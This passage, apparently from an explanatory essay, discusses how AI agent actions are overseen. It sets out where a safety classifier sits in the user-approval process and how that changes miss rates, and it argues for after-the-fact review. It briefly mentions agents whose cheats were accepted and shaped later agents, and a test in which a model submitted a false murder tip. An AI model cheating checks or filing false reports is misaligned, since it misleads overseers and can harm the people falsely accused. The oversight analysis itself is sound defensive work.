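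Anthropic's classifier goes further by making some decisions itself. How much this helps depends on its place in the approval process, which Anthropic hasn't made clear for Duet. For example, a tired user might approve half of all bad requests without noticing, and the classifier might miss 17% of them, as it did in Claude Code. If the classifier checks every action after the user approves it, a bad action goes ahead only when both miss it, which happens 8.5% of the time. But if the classifier only decides which actions the user sees, the 17% it misses go ahead unseen, along with half of the other 83%, for a total of 58.5%, almost seven times as many.

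A careless approval can also affect other agents. An automatic check supplied the "accepted" label in Vaid's main experiments, but an engineer who merged a cheat without reading it might well influence the next agent in the same way. Reversing the approval later would only partly undo the effect.

Some mistakes will get past both the classifier and the person, so somebody also needs to review what the agent did. Anthropic's test produced the false murder tip on a Saturday in July. A weekly check of the forms its models submitted could have found it by the following Saturday, instead of in the fall.
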